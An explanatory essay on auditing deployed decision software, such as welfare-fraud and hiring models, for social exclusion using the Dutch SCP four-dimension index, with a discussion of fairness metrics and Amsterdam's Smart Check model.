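# Auditing AI systems for social exclusion with a four-dimension model

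## What social exclusion means and what an AI audit examines

Social exclusion is a term from sociology and social policy for the position of people who fall behind the rest of their society in several respects at once. In *Descendants of Hardship*, Vrooman, Hoff and Guiaux (2015) describe it as an accumulation of disadvantage in which people lag behind in what it takes to be a full member of their society. Researchers at the Netherlands Institute for Social Research (SCP) have turned this idea into a model with four dimensions, which they measure with questionnaires.

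An AI audit is a structured examination of how software affects people once an organisation has put it to use. Welfare offices, banks and employers use such software to score, rank, verify or decide about people. The Dutch model could give auditors a list of what to look for in people's lives after those decisions. It is an open question whether the list works, and whether it helps auditors find harms that a fairness metric (a number comparing a system's outputs or errors between groups) leaves out.

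### Two traditions and four dimensions

The modern term comes from France, where René Lenoir, a secretary of state, published *Les Exclus* in 1974. According to van Bergen (2022), in *Measuring social exclusion in routine public health surveys*, he meant people at the fringes of society: those with mental or physical disabilities, people with addictions, offenders, and households with many problems at once. Mass unemployment then widened the meaning to include the long-term unemployed. French writers drew on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who in 1897 tried to explain suicide partly by "anomie", a condition in which a community gives its members little moral guidance. They focused on whether a person still had ties to others and shared their norms. Silver (2007), in *The process of social exclusion*, stays close to this tradition, defining exclusion as a progressive rupture of the "social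 bond", the relations, institutions and identities that hold a society together.

British and American researchers came to social exclusion through the study of poverty. They started from relative deprivation, the idea that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with a group that matters to them. Peter Townsend, the British sociologist who did most to make this measurable, wrote in 1979 of people whose resources fall so far below the average that they are "excluded from ordinary living patterns, customs and activities". Levitas (2006), in *The concept and measurement of social exclusion*, adds that the term later caught on in Britain partly because Conservative politicians between 1979 and 1997 denied that poverty existed, and "exclusion" gave people another word to use. British surveys did touch on social life. Townsend's list of deprivations included an item on having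 family or friends round for a meal, but it recorded whether a household had the means to do this and gave little indication of whether anyone came.

The European Union took up the term "social exclusion" in the 1990s without settling what it meant. Else Øyen, a Norwegian sociologist, complained in 1997 that researchers were "running all over the place arranging seminars and conferences" to find some content for it.

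Gerda Jehoel-Gijsbers of the SCP reviewed this literature for a 2004 study, *Sociale uitsluiting in Nederland* (Social exclusion in the Netherlands), and combined the traditions. That study and *Explaining Social Exclusion*, which she published with Cok Vrooman in 2007, divide exclusion into an economic-structural half, which draws mainly on the British and American work, and a socio-cultural half, which draws mainly on the French. Each half has two dimensions. *Sociale uitsluiting* (Jehoel-Gijsbers, Smits and colleagues, 2009) restates the scheme and lists signs for each dimension.

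Material deprivation, one of the two economic dimensions, means going without basic goods and services, or falling into debt or arrears, for lack of money. The 2009 list also includes being unable to borrow. The other economic dimension is access to social rights, which concerns whether people actually obtain basic provision such as benefits, health care, education and decent housing, not just whether they are entitled to it. Waiting lists and financial barriers are typical signs of poor access. This dimension also covers legal aid, debt counselling, help with finding work, and the services of banks and insurers, so private companies as well as public bodies can block access.

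On the socio-cultural side, social participation covers contact with other people, social networks and involvement in social life. Normative integration means compliance with the dominant norms and values of a society. Signs that it is lacking include a weak work ethic, not voting, delinquency and misuse of social security. The researchers have had the most trouble with this dimension. Jehoel-Gijsbers and her co-authors concede that the 2004 study found no good indicators for it, but they hold that the concept of social exclusion is incomplete without it.

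A person who falls short on one dimension is not necessarily socially excluded. Someone with little money may have close friends and free health care, and Vrooman and colleagues allow such advantages to partly make up for the material shortfall.

### Relative, gradual and somebody's doing

Three features of the concept bear directly on how an auditor would use it.

Exclusion is relative to a particular society. Jehoel-Gijsbers and colleagues say that nobody can draw an exact line between enough and too little, even though words like "basic" and "decent" in the definitions above suggest a fixed minimum. In practice they compare a person's position with that of others in the same society. The same circumstance can also mean different things in different places. In Silver's example, living alone looks like a disadvantage where family solidarity matters a great deal and like independence in an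 individualistic society. An auditor therefore has to know what is normal where a system operates. Losing a bank account, for example, is much worse where landlords and employers deal only in transfers than where most people pay in cash.

Social exclusion is also a matter of degree. Silver describes a continuum along which people move towards or away from inclusion, and she notes that no country or scholar has set an exclusion threshold comparable to a poverty line. In *Measuring social exclusion in routine public health surveys*, van Bergen, Hoff and colleagues (2014) treat exclusion as increasing with both the number and the size of a person's shortfalls. They describe a person with deficiencies on only one dimension as excluded "to some extent", whereas Vrooman and his co-authors reserve the term for people who are deprived on several dimensions at once. The stricter definition suits an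 audit better, because otherwise every refused application would count as social exclusion and the term would mean no more than "harm".

The degree of exclusion also depends on how long the disadvantage lasts. Jehoel-Gijsbers and her co-authors see little sense in speaking of exclusion when a shortfall has lasted only a month or so, and the 2004 study required that the disadvantage be long-lasting, with little prospect of improvement. By that standard, if a computer error stops a benefit payment and a clerk restores it four days later, that is a fault in the service, but it could count as exclusion if the payment stays stopped for a year while rent arrears build up.

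Finally, the 2007 study requires any account of exclusion to include the agents that exclude people, and it places them at several levels. Governments exclude through the way they assign legal rights and duties. Communities exclude through the way they treat outsiders. Businesses and welfare organisations exclude their clients, and the SCP researchers give the example of a bank that refuses someone an account because of their postcode. If the bank writes that rule into software, it is still the agent, because it chose the rule and can withdraw it. An audit that names only "the algorithm" leaves out the party that can change the rule. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, includes impersonal forces such as globalisation among the possible causes of exclusion, but an auditor can do little about them.

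The Dutch researchers also count the individual as a possible agent of exclusion. Silver, however, finds it hard to call voluntary withdrawal "exclusion", and she warns that people who seem to withdraw may be reacting to poor treatment. Replying to a similar view, Jehoel-Gijsbers and her co-authors argue that addiction, dropping out of school and crime result at least partly from people's own choices and can still lead to exclusion. If a welfare office wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud and the claimant never applies for anything again, a survey could record that as self-exclusion. The accusation is what matters to an auditor, so Silver's warning deserves more weight in an audit than it has in the Dutch model.

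### The risk of exclusion and exclusion itself

The SCP model separates exclusion that has already happened from risk factors that make it more likely, such as low income, unemployment, poor health and low education. According to Van Bergen, a low income raises the chance of exclusion, but exclusion occurs only if material deprivation follows, in the form of arrears, debts or too little money for daily necessities. People on low incomes sometimes avoid this because relatives help them or because they grow some of their own food. The economist Amartya Sen draws a similar distinction between capabilities, meaning what people are in a position to do or be, and functionings, meaning what they actually achieve. In these terms, a risk factor corresponds to a missing capability, and exclusion to a functioning that a person has not attained.

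Evidence on unemployment shows why the separation matters. An international comparison by Serge Paugam and Helen Russell, cited in the 2009 SCP report, found that people's personal networks did not shrink when they became unemployed, and that in many countries the unemployed had more social contact than people with jobs. A 1999 British survey also found that people without work had more social contacts than full-time workers. A researcher who used unemployment as a stand-in for isolation would have got the direction of the relationship wrong.

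Public policy often blurs the risk of social exclusion with exclusion itself. The European Union set out to reduce the number of people "at risk of poverty or social exclusion" by 20 million, and it tracks them by relative poverty, severe material deprivation and how little the members of a household work. Of those three, only material deprivation counts as exclusion in the Dutch model. Jehoel-Gijsbers, Smits and colleagues (2008), in *Sociale uitsluiting in beeld gebracht*, prefer to measure exclusion directly. They also show risk and exclusion as affecting each other, since exclusion can damage a person's health or schooling and so raise the risk of further exclusion.

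If a hiring tool wrongly rejects a candidate who then stays out of work, the tool has raised that person's risk of exclusion, but under this rule the auditor cannot report exclusion until arrears or some other shortfall appears. People who regard the lost job as the harm will think the model too slow, but the rule stops auditors from assuming consequences that nobody has checked. Being unemployed is a risk factor, while being shut out of a public job-placement service is a shortfall in social rights, so software that decides who gets help finding work can directly affect a dimension of exclusion.

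### From a score to an audit

Here, a deployed system is software in real use that scores, ranks, verifies or decides about people. Most such systems turn data about a person into a score. A threshold divides the scores, and an official or a machine acts on the result, for example by opening an investigation or refusing a loan. Simple rules, such as the postcode rule, skip the score. A language model may produce a written assessment instead of a score, for a caseworker to read. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) defines an algorithmic system broadly enough to cover all of these, as any socio-technical system influenced by at least one algorithm, including the human judgement around it.

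Things can go wrong at each step. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) gives an example from face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of the US Congress, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have set the confidence threshold at the 99% it recommended for public safety. The ACLU answered that it had used the default setting of 80% because real users probably would too. Input data also vary in quality, and some police departments have fed face recognition software with composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges, who act at the last step, follow the recommendations of risk assessment tools inconsistently. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that audits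 are most meaningful when they examine actual conditions of use from end to end. The SCP model would require this, because code does not show whether a person is behind on rent.

Audits have their own history in social research. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic organisations worked with researchers to document racial discrimination, because civil rights had little statutory protection and persuasion depended on evidence. During the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies that sent people to look for housing, to test whether sellers and landlords treated Black and white home-seekers differently. Later researchers moved towards correspondence studies, which use written applications instead of people. In the best-known of these, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each,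 systematically varying the applicants' apparent race. Black applicants received markedly fewer callbacks.

These field experiments isolate the effect of one characteristic well, but they cover only a single moment. Vecchione and her co-authors cite an analysis of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. Such experiments fall even further short as audits of social exclusion, because even a job offer comes well before anything the SCP model covers.

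Researchers now use the term "algorithmic audit" loosely, for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, whether they run an experiment with fake user accounts, observe outcomes without intervening or inspect the code. Bandy screened more than 500 papers and kept 62 audits of systems in public or commercial use. Of these, 29 examined distortion (such as search results that favour certain news outlets), 21 examined discrimination, and the rest examined exploitation or misjudgement. Search engines were the most common target, with 25 studies. Bandy left out nine papers about how people experience or perceive an algorithmic system, because they studied human behaviour rather than the machine's. That is sensible for a review of audits, but an audit of social exclusion would have to study people's experiences, because in the Dutch model, exclusion is a characteristic of individual people and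 is measured by asking them about their lives.

Literature searches have found no published audit that applies the four-dimension model to an AI system. Vrooman and his co-authors mention that people with limited skills may be unable to master new information technology, but being unable to use a computer is a different problem from being assessed by one. An audit based on the model is therefore a proposal, and it draws on separate literatures: the SCP's definitions and survey questions, auditors' methods for testing software, and investigations of particular systems, most of which addressed other questions.

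## How the four dimensions are measured in people

The SCP researchers turn questionnaire answers into an overall exclusion score, called the index, and a score for each of the four dimensions, called a subscale. Vrooman and colleagues note that the original 2004 instrument had 72 variables and that later versions have far fewer. An auditor would probably choose between a 15-item index that the SCP designed for research on social and economic policy and a 17-item index that Dutch public health services include in their surveys.

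### From 232 items to 15

Stella Hoff and Cok Vrooman of the SCP built the 15-item index. They began with four focus groups to find out whether the theoretical concept matched what exclusion meant to people in the Netherlands. The groups were made up of "average citizens", with people with little education or a low income over-represented. According to van Bergen and colleagues, participants spoke of being very lonely, being in debt and not holding the door for somebody. Participants also judged a long draft questionnaire, which the researchers revised after each session. Eight more people then took part in cognitive interviews, which test how respondents understand each question and its possible answers.

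Published counts of the resulting questions differ. In their 2014 article, van Bergen and colleagues counted 232 questions, while the breakdown in van Bergen's thesis adds up to 190: 45 on social participation, 26 on material deprivation, 81 on access to social rights and 38 on normative integration. About 650 Dutch adults answered the questions. The researchers then used statistical analysis to reduce the set to 15, with three for social rights, which had started with the most, and four for each of the other dimensions.

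The SCP repeated the exercise with a new sample in June 2012. The survey drew 947 responses from 1,398 panel members and oversampled households on less than 980 euros a month (Hoff, 2013, *Social Exclusion*). Respondents reported whether they could make a sudden but necessary payment of one thousand euros without borrowing, whether anyone in the household had needed a doctor or dentist in the past year but had not gone, and whether they took empty glass to the recycling container. Such questions record a person's situation but not its cause, so someone who lost a benefit through a computer error would give the same answer about the thousand euros as someone who gambled away their savings.

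### How four sets of answers become one score

Hoff and Vrooman selected the items with nonlinear canonical correlation analysis. Ordinary canonical correlation identifies what two groups of variables have in common. This analysis has four groups, one for each dimension, and a program called OVERALS compares them all with an unmeasured common score, which Van Bergen and colleagues call the "unknown compromise set".

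To find the common score, the program first gives every respondent a provisional one. For each dimension, it then assigns a number to every possible answer and a weight to every item, so that the weighted combination of answers comes as close as possible to that score. Next it moves the common score to the middle of the four combinations, and it repeats the cycle until the numbers settle. The method is "nonlinear" because the steps between answers can be unequal, so "sometimes" may end up much nearer to "never" than to "often".

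Each item gets a loading, which shows how closely it follows the common score, and a weight, which shows what it adds beyond the other items on the same dimension. Researchers drop items with a loading below 0.300 or a weight below 0.100, one at a time, and run the analysis again.

The program also calculates how much of the variation in the common score each dimension accounts for. In the 17-item index, the figures are 0.54 for social participation, 0.49 for material deprivation, 0.53 for social rights and 0.43 for normative integration. Their average is the eigenvalue, E, which is 0.50. Researchers convert it into a canonical correlation, r, with a formula in which K is the number of sets:

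r = (K × E − 1) / (K − 1)

For K = 4 and E = 0.50, this gives (4 × 0.50 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 1/3, or 0.33. The conversion is necessary because E cannot fall to zero. Even if the four dimensions were uncorrelated, the common score could match one of them perfectly and the other three not at all, for an average of 0.25. The formula turns that 0.25 into a correlation of zero, and a perfect match on all four dimensions into a correlation of one.

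The result is close to the average correlation between pairs of dimensions. In the 17-item index, the pairwise correlations range from 0.26, between material deprivation and normative integration, to 0.37, between social participation and social rights. The SCP researchers treat a canonical correlation of 0.30 or more as a sign that the four sets share an underlying concept. The 15-item index reaches 0.38, and the 17-item index meets the threshold by a smaller margin.

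A correlation of 0.33 is modest. One dimension accounts for only about 11% of the variation in another, so an auditor who knows that someone is in arrears knows very little about whether they have friends. This is a good reason to measure all four dimensions. It is also a reason for caution about the single index, because two people with the same overall score can have quite different problems.

### The 17-item index for health surveys

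Dutch municipal health services survey adults every four years. They had no room for 15 more questions, several of which overlapped with their own questions on loneliness, housing and money, so Van Bergen and colleagues tried to rebuild the index from questions the services already asked. They used 2008 surveys from the four largest cities, with 20,877 respondents, and found usable questions on three of the dimensions. They found none on the fourth, normative integration, and none about going without basic goods.

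For the 2012 survey, they added nine SCP items to fill these gaps. In 2017, van Bergen, Hoff and colleagues reported the results in *Social Exclusion Index-for Health Surveys (SEI-HS)*. The respondents were 258,928 adults from 19 of the country's 28 health service regions, 45.7% of those invited. The researchers split them at random into two halves of 129,464, built the index in the development half and repeated the analysis in the validation half. This guards against chance patterns in the data, which methods that search for the best weights also pick up, because a pattern that arises by chance in one half is unlikely to recur in the other. The figures for material deprivation, social rights and normative integration each differed by 0.01 between the halves, and the figure for participation was the same. Both halves came from the same country and year, however, so the test does not show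 whether the weights would hold elsewhere.

Three of the 20 candidate items dropped out, which left nine from the health survey and eight from the SCP.

| Dimension | Items, with their weights | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social participation | Sense of emptiness (0.13); someone to talk to about daily problems (0.13); contact with neighbours (0.36); people to lean on (0.15); missing the company of others (0.16); often feeling rejected (0.23) | 0.75 |
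| Material deprivation | Difficulty getting by on the household income (0.31); enough money to heat the home (0.09), for club memberships (0.30) and to visit others (0.21) | 0.73 |
| Social rights | Whether people in the neighbourhood get along (0.43); satisfaction with housing (0.45); going without medical or dental treatment (0.20) | about 0.3 |
| Normative integration | Giving to good causes (0.28); doing something for neighbours (0.32); using the bottle bank (0.21); seeing work as just a way of earning money (0.29) | about 0.3 |

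To check that the index measures exclusion, the researchers tested whether scores were higher in groups that earlier studies had linked to exclusion, and found that they were in every case. The association was strongest for people at high risk of anxiety and depression (0.36, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), followed by people in fair or poor health and people who were unemployed or on benefits (both 0.31). The 15-item index, tested on a much smaller sample, had shown no relationship with being on benefits. Many deployed systems assess welfare claimants, so the larger study gives an auditor better grounds for using the 17-item version with them.

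### Working out a subscale score

To score a dimension, researchers take the number that the program has assigned to each of a person's answers, multiply it by the weight of the item and add up the results. They allow one missing answer per subscale. For material deprivation, the sum is:

score = 0.31 × income + 0.09 × heating + 0.30 × clubs + 0.21 × visits

Van Bergen and colleagues publish the numbers for each answer only as a graph, so this example uses invented values of 2 for an answer that indicates a problem and −0.3 for one that does not. A woman who has difficulty getting by, can heat her home, cannot afford a club membership and can visit her family scores 0.62 − 0.027 + 0.60 − 0.063, or 1.13. A man who gives the same answers except that he cannot heat his home and can afford a club membership scores 0.62 + 0.18 − 0.09 − 0.063, or about 0.65.

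Most people would say that the man is worse off. His score is lower because an item's weight reflects how much it adds to the prediction of the common score, and heating adds little once the other three answers are known. The real numbers differ from item to item and could narrow the gap, since few Dutch households lack the money for heating and the program can give a rare answer an extreme value. Even so, a weight does not measure how serious a hardship is. If a stopped benefit leaves people in cold homes, an auditor should report the number of people affected separately and not rely on the subscale to show it.

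### How well the scales hold together

Cronbach's alpha, in the last column of the table, measures how closely the items on a scale are related. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they duplicate each other, and it rises with the number of items. Van Bergen and colleagues set 0.70 as the minimum. Social participation and material deprivation meet it, while social rights and normative integration are far below it.

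For the four deprivation items, an alpha of 0.73 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.4 between any two items. On the two weak scales, an alpha of 0.3 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.1, so knowing that someone is unhappy with their housing barely helps in guessing whether they have missed a dental appointment.

The researchers attribute this to how they chose the items. Canonical correlation keeps questions that relate to the other dimensions, whether or not they relate to each other, and it removed questions on access to education, legal aid, banking and help with finding work. Van Bergen and colleagues conclude that the subscales are useful only as parts of the whole index. This is awkward for auditors of welfare or banking systems, who would be most interested in the social rights subscale on its own.

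A high alpha does not necessarily mean that a scale covers its whole dimension. Vrooman and colleagues made a separate index for children aged 8 to 17, and its social rights scale had an alpha of 0.84. Children answered its items consistently because six of the seven asked nearly the same thing, about play areas and meeting places. The scale had no items on health care or on being refused a place at a school. The children's scale for normative integration, which consisted of items on bullying and suspension from school, had an alpha of 0.20.

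An auditor can still use the weak subscales to compare large groups, where random errors tend to cancel out, but should not use them to judge whether a particular person has become excluded. Publishing the answers to each social rights question separately and adding questions about the service under audit would be safer. The answers to the added questions would have to stay outside the index, which has weights only for its own 17 items.

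### Whether the questions mean the same to everyone

When the health services first used the index in 2012, they found that 20.0% of adults of Surinamese origin, 20.9% of those of Moroccan origin and 28.7% of those of Turkish origin in the four largest cities were moderately to strongly excluded, compared with 4.2% of native Dutch adults. Some people suspected that the questions were culturally biased. An auditor has to take this seriously, because comparing ethnic groups is often the main point of an audit, and a biased questionnaire could make a system look discriminatory when it is not, or hide discrimination that exists.

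Van Bergen, van Loon and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the cross-cultural validity of the Dutch version* (2019), with survey data from 3,976 people in the three immigrant groups and 19,318 native Dutch respondents. They looked for items that people from different groups answer differently even though they are equally excluded. They sorted respondents into three levels on the relevant dimension, predicted each answer from the level alone, and checked whether adding the person's background improved the prediction. None of the 17 items showed an improvement above the threshold they had set.

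That is reassuring about individual items, but the levels come from the same questions that the test is meant to check. If every question on material deprivation overstated hardship in one group to the same extent, the whole group would move up a level and the test would not detect the bias. The researchers also examined whether the items fall into the same four dimensions in each group. They call the fit "acceptable", although each immigrant group met only one of their five criteria for a good fit. The Dutch population as a whole had met two, so the model fits imperfectly in all groups and only slightly worse among immigrants.

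In the second part of the study, interviewers spoke to 52 people with high exclusion scores: 11 of Surinamese, 9 of Moroccan, 10 of Turkish and 22 of native Dutch origin. They read out the items as worded and asked people to talk about their answers. Of the 33 people who discussed the statement that work is "just" a way of earning money, 12 misunderstood it, and most of them thought it meant that work was an unjust way of earning money. Three Surinamese respondents thought the item on heating costs was about whether the house could get warm, and one of them had not yet been through a Dutch winter. Whether people had enough money to visit others depended partly on distance, since immigrants' relatives tend to live further away. The normative items caused the most trouble in all four groups, mainly because people who could not afford to give to charity, or were too ill to help a neighbour,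 appeared to be rejecting social norms.

The social participation scale includes the statement "I often feel rejected", which is meant to measure loneliness. Six respondents, three immigrants and three native Dutch, misunderstood it and said they felt rejected by their employer or by institutions such as the tax office or the employee insurance agency. This misunderstanding matters particularly for audits of public services, because a false accusation of fraud could raise a claimant's participation score even if they had lost no friends. An auditor who sees that score rise should check the individual items before concluding that people have become isolated.

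Van Bergen and colleagues conclude that the differences between the groups are real. The evidence broadly supports this, since most misunderstandings also occurred among native Dutch respondents and could hardly explain rates five to seven times as high. The exact size of the gap is less certain. Only 26% to 28% of the immigrants invited answered the survey, compared with 48% of the native Dutch, and the interviews left out people with low scores, who may have misread the same questions in the other direction.

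### Setting the cut-off

Policymakers want to know how many people are excluded, so researchers have to set a threshold on the scale. For the 15-item index, Hoff and Vrooman plotted scores against people's own feelings of being excluded and placed the threshold where gaps appeared. By this measure, just under 5% of Dutch adults were seriously excluded. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) counts dimensions instead. Its *Social exclusion* reports that 4.2% of the population are among the most excluded on at least two dimensions.

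The 17-item index classifies people by their percentile in the Dutch adult population. Those up to the 85th percentile have "little or no" exclusion, those between the 85th and the 95th have "some", and those above the 95th are "moderately to strongly" excluded. Van Bergen and colleagues chose these cutoffs with health service epidemiologists, partly because municipalities like to aim expensive help at a small group. They describe the choice as arbitrary and argue that a more technical method would only disguise this.

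About 5% of adults were counted as excluded in 2012 because the researchers set the cutoff at the 95th percentile, which always leaves about 5% above it. For that reason, the figure does not confirm the similar one from the 15-item index, which could have come out at 2% or 12%.

This becomes a serious problem for an audit if somebody recalculates the percentiles with each new survey. Suppose a country introduces software to detect benefit fraud, and over the next two years the software wrongly cuts off thousands of people, who fall into debt and stop seeing their friends. Their scores rise, but so does the 95th percentile, so the next survey again finds that 5% of the population is excluded, however large the harm.

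The remedy is to fix the cut-off before the system starts and apply the same value afterwards. Van Bergen and colleagues did something similar in a 2016 study of 33,285 residents of the four largest cities. Using the national cut-off from 2012, they found that 10.3% of adults were moderately to strongly excluded, ranging from 7.1% in Utrecht to 13.8% in The Hague. This shows that the percentage can change when the cut-off is fixed. It does not show that exclusion had doubled in four years, because the cut-off was based on the whole country and the cities differ from it. Among adults who were unemployed, unable to work because of disability or on social assistance, 34.1% were above the cut-off. An auditor of a welfare system should therefore expect a starting level closer to a third than to 5%, and needs to measure it among claimants before the system starts.

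An auditor who applies the index to new data has to keep the original item weights, the numbers assigned to answers and the scaling, as well as the cut-off. The index is built to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so running the whole analysis again on new data would reset the average to 0 even if everyone had become worse off. Keeping the original calculation is feasible because Van Bergen and colleagues offer the computer code for calculating scores on request.

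The percentage of people above the cut-off also misses some changes. Someone already above it can lose their home without altering the percentage, while a small setback can push someone else over it. Reporting average scores as well would help. Small samples can also hide changes. If a system wrongly stops the benefits of 500 people in a city of 100,000 adults, and all of them cross the cut-off, the share of excluded adults rises by half a percentage point. A random survey of 1,000 residents has a margin of error of about 1.4 points at that level of exclusion, so it would probably miss the change. The auditor would have to survey the people the system assessed. Response rates in the four cities fell from 50% in 2008 to 33% in 2016, and a change in who answers can look like a change in exclusion. The health surveys also leave out homeless people and residents of institutions.

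A fixed cut-off fits poorly with the idea that exclusion is relative to a society, because what counts as normal changes. The children's index, which used 2008 data, counted not having an iPod as a sign of material deprivation. Over two or three years such changes are small, and a fixed baseline is clearly the better choice. An auditor who followed a system for ten years would have to replace some questions, and could link the old and new scores by giving both versions to the same respondents once.

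## What a fairness metric tests and whom it leaves out

The SCP's index records how people live, whereas a fairness metric is based on whom a system flagged and whether each flag was right. An auditor can calculate the metric from an organisation's files without speaking to anybody the system has assessed. It shows whether the system treats groups alike when it makes decisions, but not what those decisions then did to people.

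### The main metrics in one example

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide which claimants to investigate. Of its 10,000 claimants, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B. The office has overpaid 400 people in A and 100 in B, so the base rate (the share of a group with the trait the model is meant to detect) is 5% in both.

In group A, the model flags 200 of the wrongly paid claimants, who are true positives (TP), and 760 honest ones, who are false positives (FP). In group B, it flags 50 wrongly paid claimants and 190 honest ones. Among the claimants it does not flag, the wrongly paid are false negatives (FN) and the honest are true negatives (TN). Auditors calculate the usual metrics from these four counts.

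| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model flags | (TP + FP) / everyone | 960 / 8,000 = 12% | 240 / 2,000 = 12% |
| False positive rate | Share of honest people that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 760 / 7,600 = 10% | 190 / 1,900 = 10% |
| True positive rate | Share of wrongly paid people that it flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 200 / 400 = 50% | 50 / 100 = 50% |
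| Precision | Share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 200 / 960 = 21% | 50 / 240 = 21% |

A system satisfies a metric when the figures for the two groups are equal or close enough. Since 1978, American employment regulators have used a rule of thumb for selection rates, the four-fifths ratio. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treat a result below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In the example, the ratio is 1.

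Regulators wrote this rule for hiring, where being selected benefits the applicant. With fraud flags, an auditor has to choose whether to compare the rates at which people are flagged or the rates at which they are not, and the choice can decide whether the model passes. If a model flags 12% of one group and 18% of another, the ratio of the flag rates is 0.67, which fails. The ratio of the rates for people not flagged, 82% to 88%, is 0.93, which passes.

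The model in the example passes every test in the table, yet the office investigates 950 honest people. The figures would be the same whether investigators cleared them all in an afternoon or froze their payments for three months. They would also be the same if investigations took a week in group A but half a year in group B because people in group B could not read the letters. The tests don't limit the number of errors either. A model that flagged 90% of honest claimants in each group would pass the test for equal false positive rates, as would one that flagged 1%.

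### Why the metrics conflict

The example can satisfy everything at once because both groups have the same base rate. Two formulas show what happens otherwise, with p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

precision = (p × TPR) / selection rate

Suppose the office has wrongly paid 200 people in group B instead of 100, which doubles the group's base rate to 10%. The model still flags half of them (100 people) and a tenth of the 1,800 honest claimants (180 people). The selection rate is now 14% in B and 12% in A, and precision is 36% in B and 21% in A. The model therefore fails two of the four tests, although its error rates are the same as before.

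An engineer could bring precision in group B back down to 21%, but only by making the model worse for that group. The model would have to flag 380 honest people there instead of 180, for a false positive rate of 21%, or find only 47 of the people who were wrongly paid, for a true positive rate of 24%. Either way, a rate that had been equal across groups would no longer be equal.

The same holds for any numbers. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The model would then flag honest and wrongly paid people at the same rate, which is no better than random selection. Precision can match only if the model flags no honest people or none of the wrongly paid. A perfect model would therefore equalise the last three metrics in the table, but selection rates would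 still differ because it would flag 5% of one group and 10% of the other.

An organisation that wants to call its system fair has to decide which kind of inequality it can accept, which is a judgement about harm. Amsterdam's welfare department tried to make this judgement openly.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Smart Check was a machine learning model for screening welfare applications in Amsterdam. The city gave journalists the code and let them test it, which made two detailed accounts possible. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes the audit's method. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the Pulitzer Center's copy of the article that Lighthouse produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

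Caseworkers in Amsterdam already checked every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

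The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how much each piece of information adds to a score. It used 15 pieces of information, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Flagged applications were not rejected automatically. Under the procedure described in *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms called the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the case deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

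The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. This weakens every metric in the table above except the selection rate, because the others are calculated as if the labels were correct. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with foreign applicants and the model repeated their mistakes, those mistakes would count as true positives.

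To test for bias, the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group (9.5% for both groups in the 10,000-claimant example). Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and they rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because they thought it put too much weight on efficiency. Of these metrics, the false positive share probably comes closest to measuring harm, since it counts the people who bear that burden, but it counts a phone call the same as a home visit.

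Lighthouse published figures for the first version of the model:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, by the city's measure. The false positive rate leaves out people whose applications did need investigation. Among the remaining applicants, those who were non-Dutch were 1.7 times as likely as those who were Dutch to be flagged. The model seems to disadvantage Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because their flags were more often wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases in the data were labelled "investigation-worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch cases. Because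 these base rates were so far apart and the model made many mistakes, no adjustment could have satisfied every metric.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers tended to err against women and Dutch nationals instead.

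To reduce the model's bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. They did the opposite among cases that had turned out fine. This made nationality and the label less correlated in the training data, so the model gained less from information correlated with nationality. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost the same. Internal tests also found that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

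The correction widened the gap in false discovery rates and the gap between parents and other applicants, to the disadvantage of parents. When base rates differ, equality on all the metrics at once is mathematically impossible, but a badly skewed model can improve on several of them before it reaches that limit. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstate the point when they call such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The harm to parents does not follow from the mathematics. A city spokesperson confirmed that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

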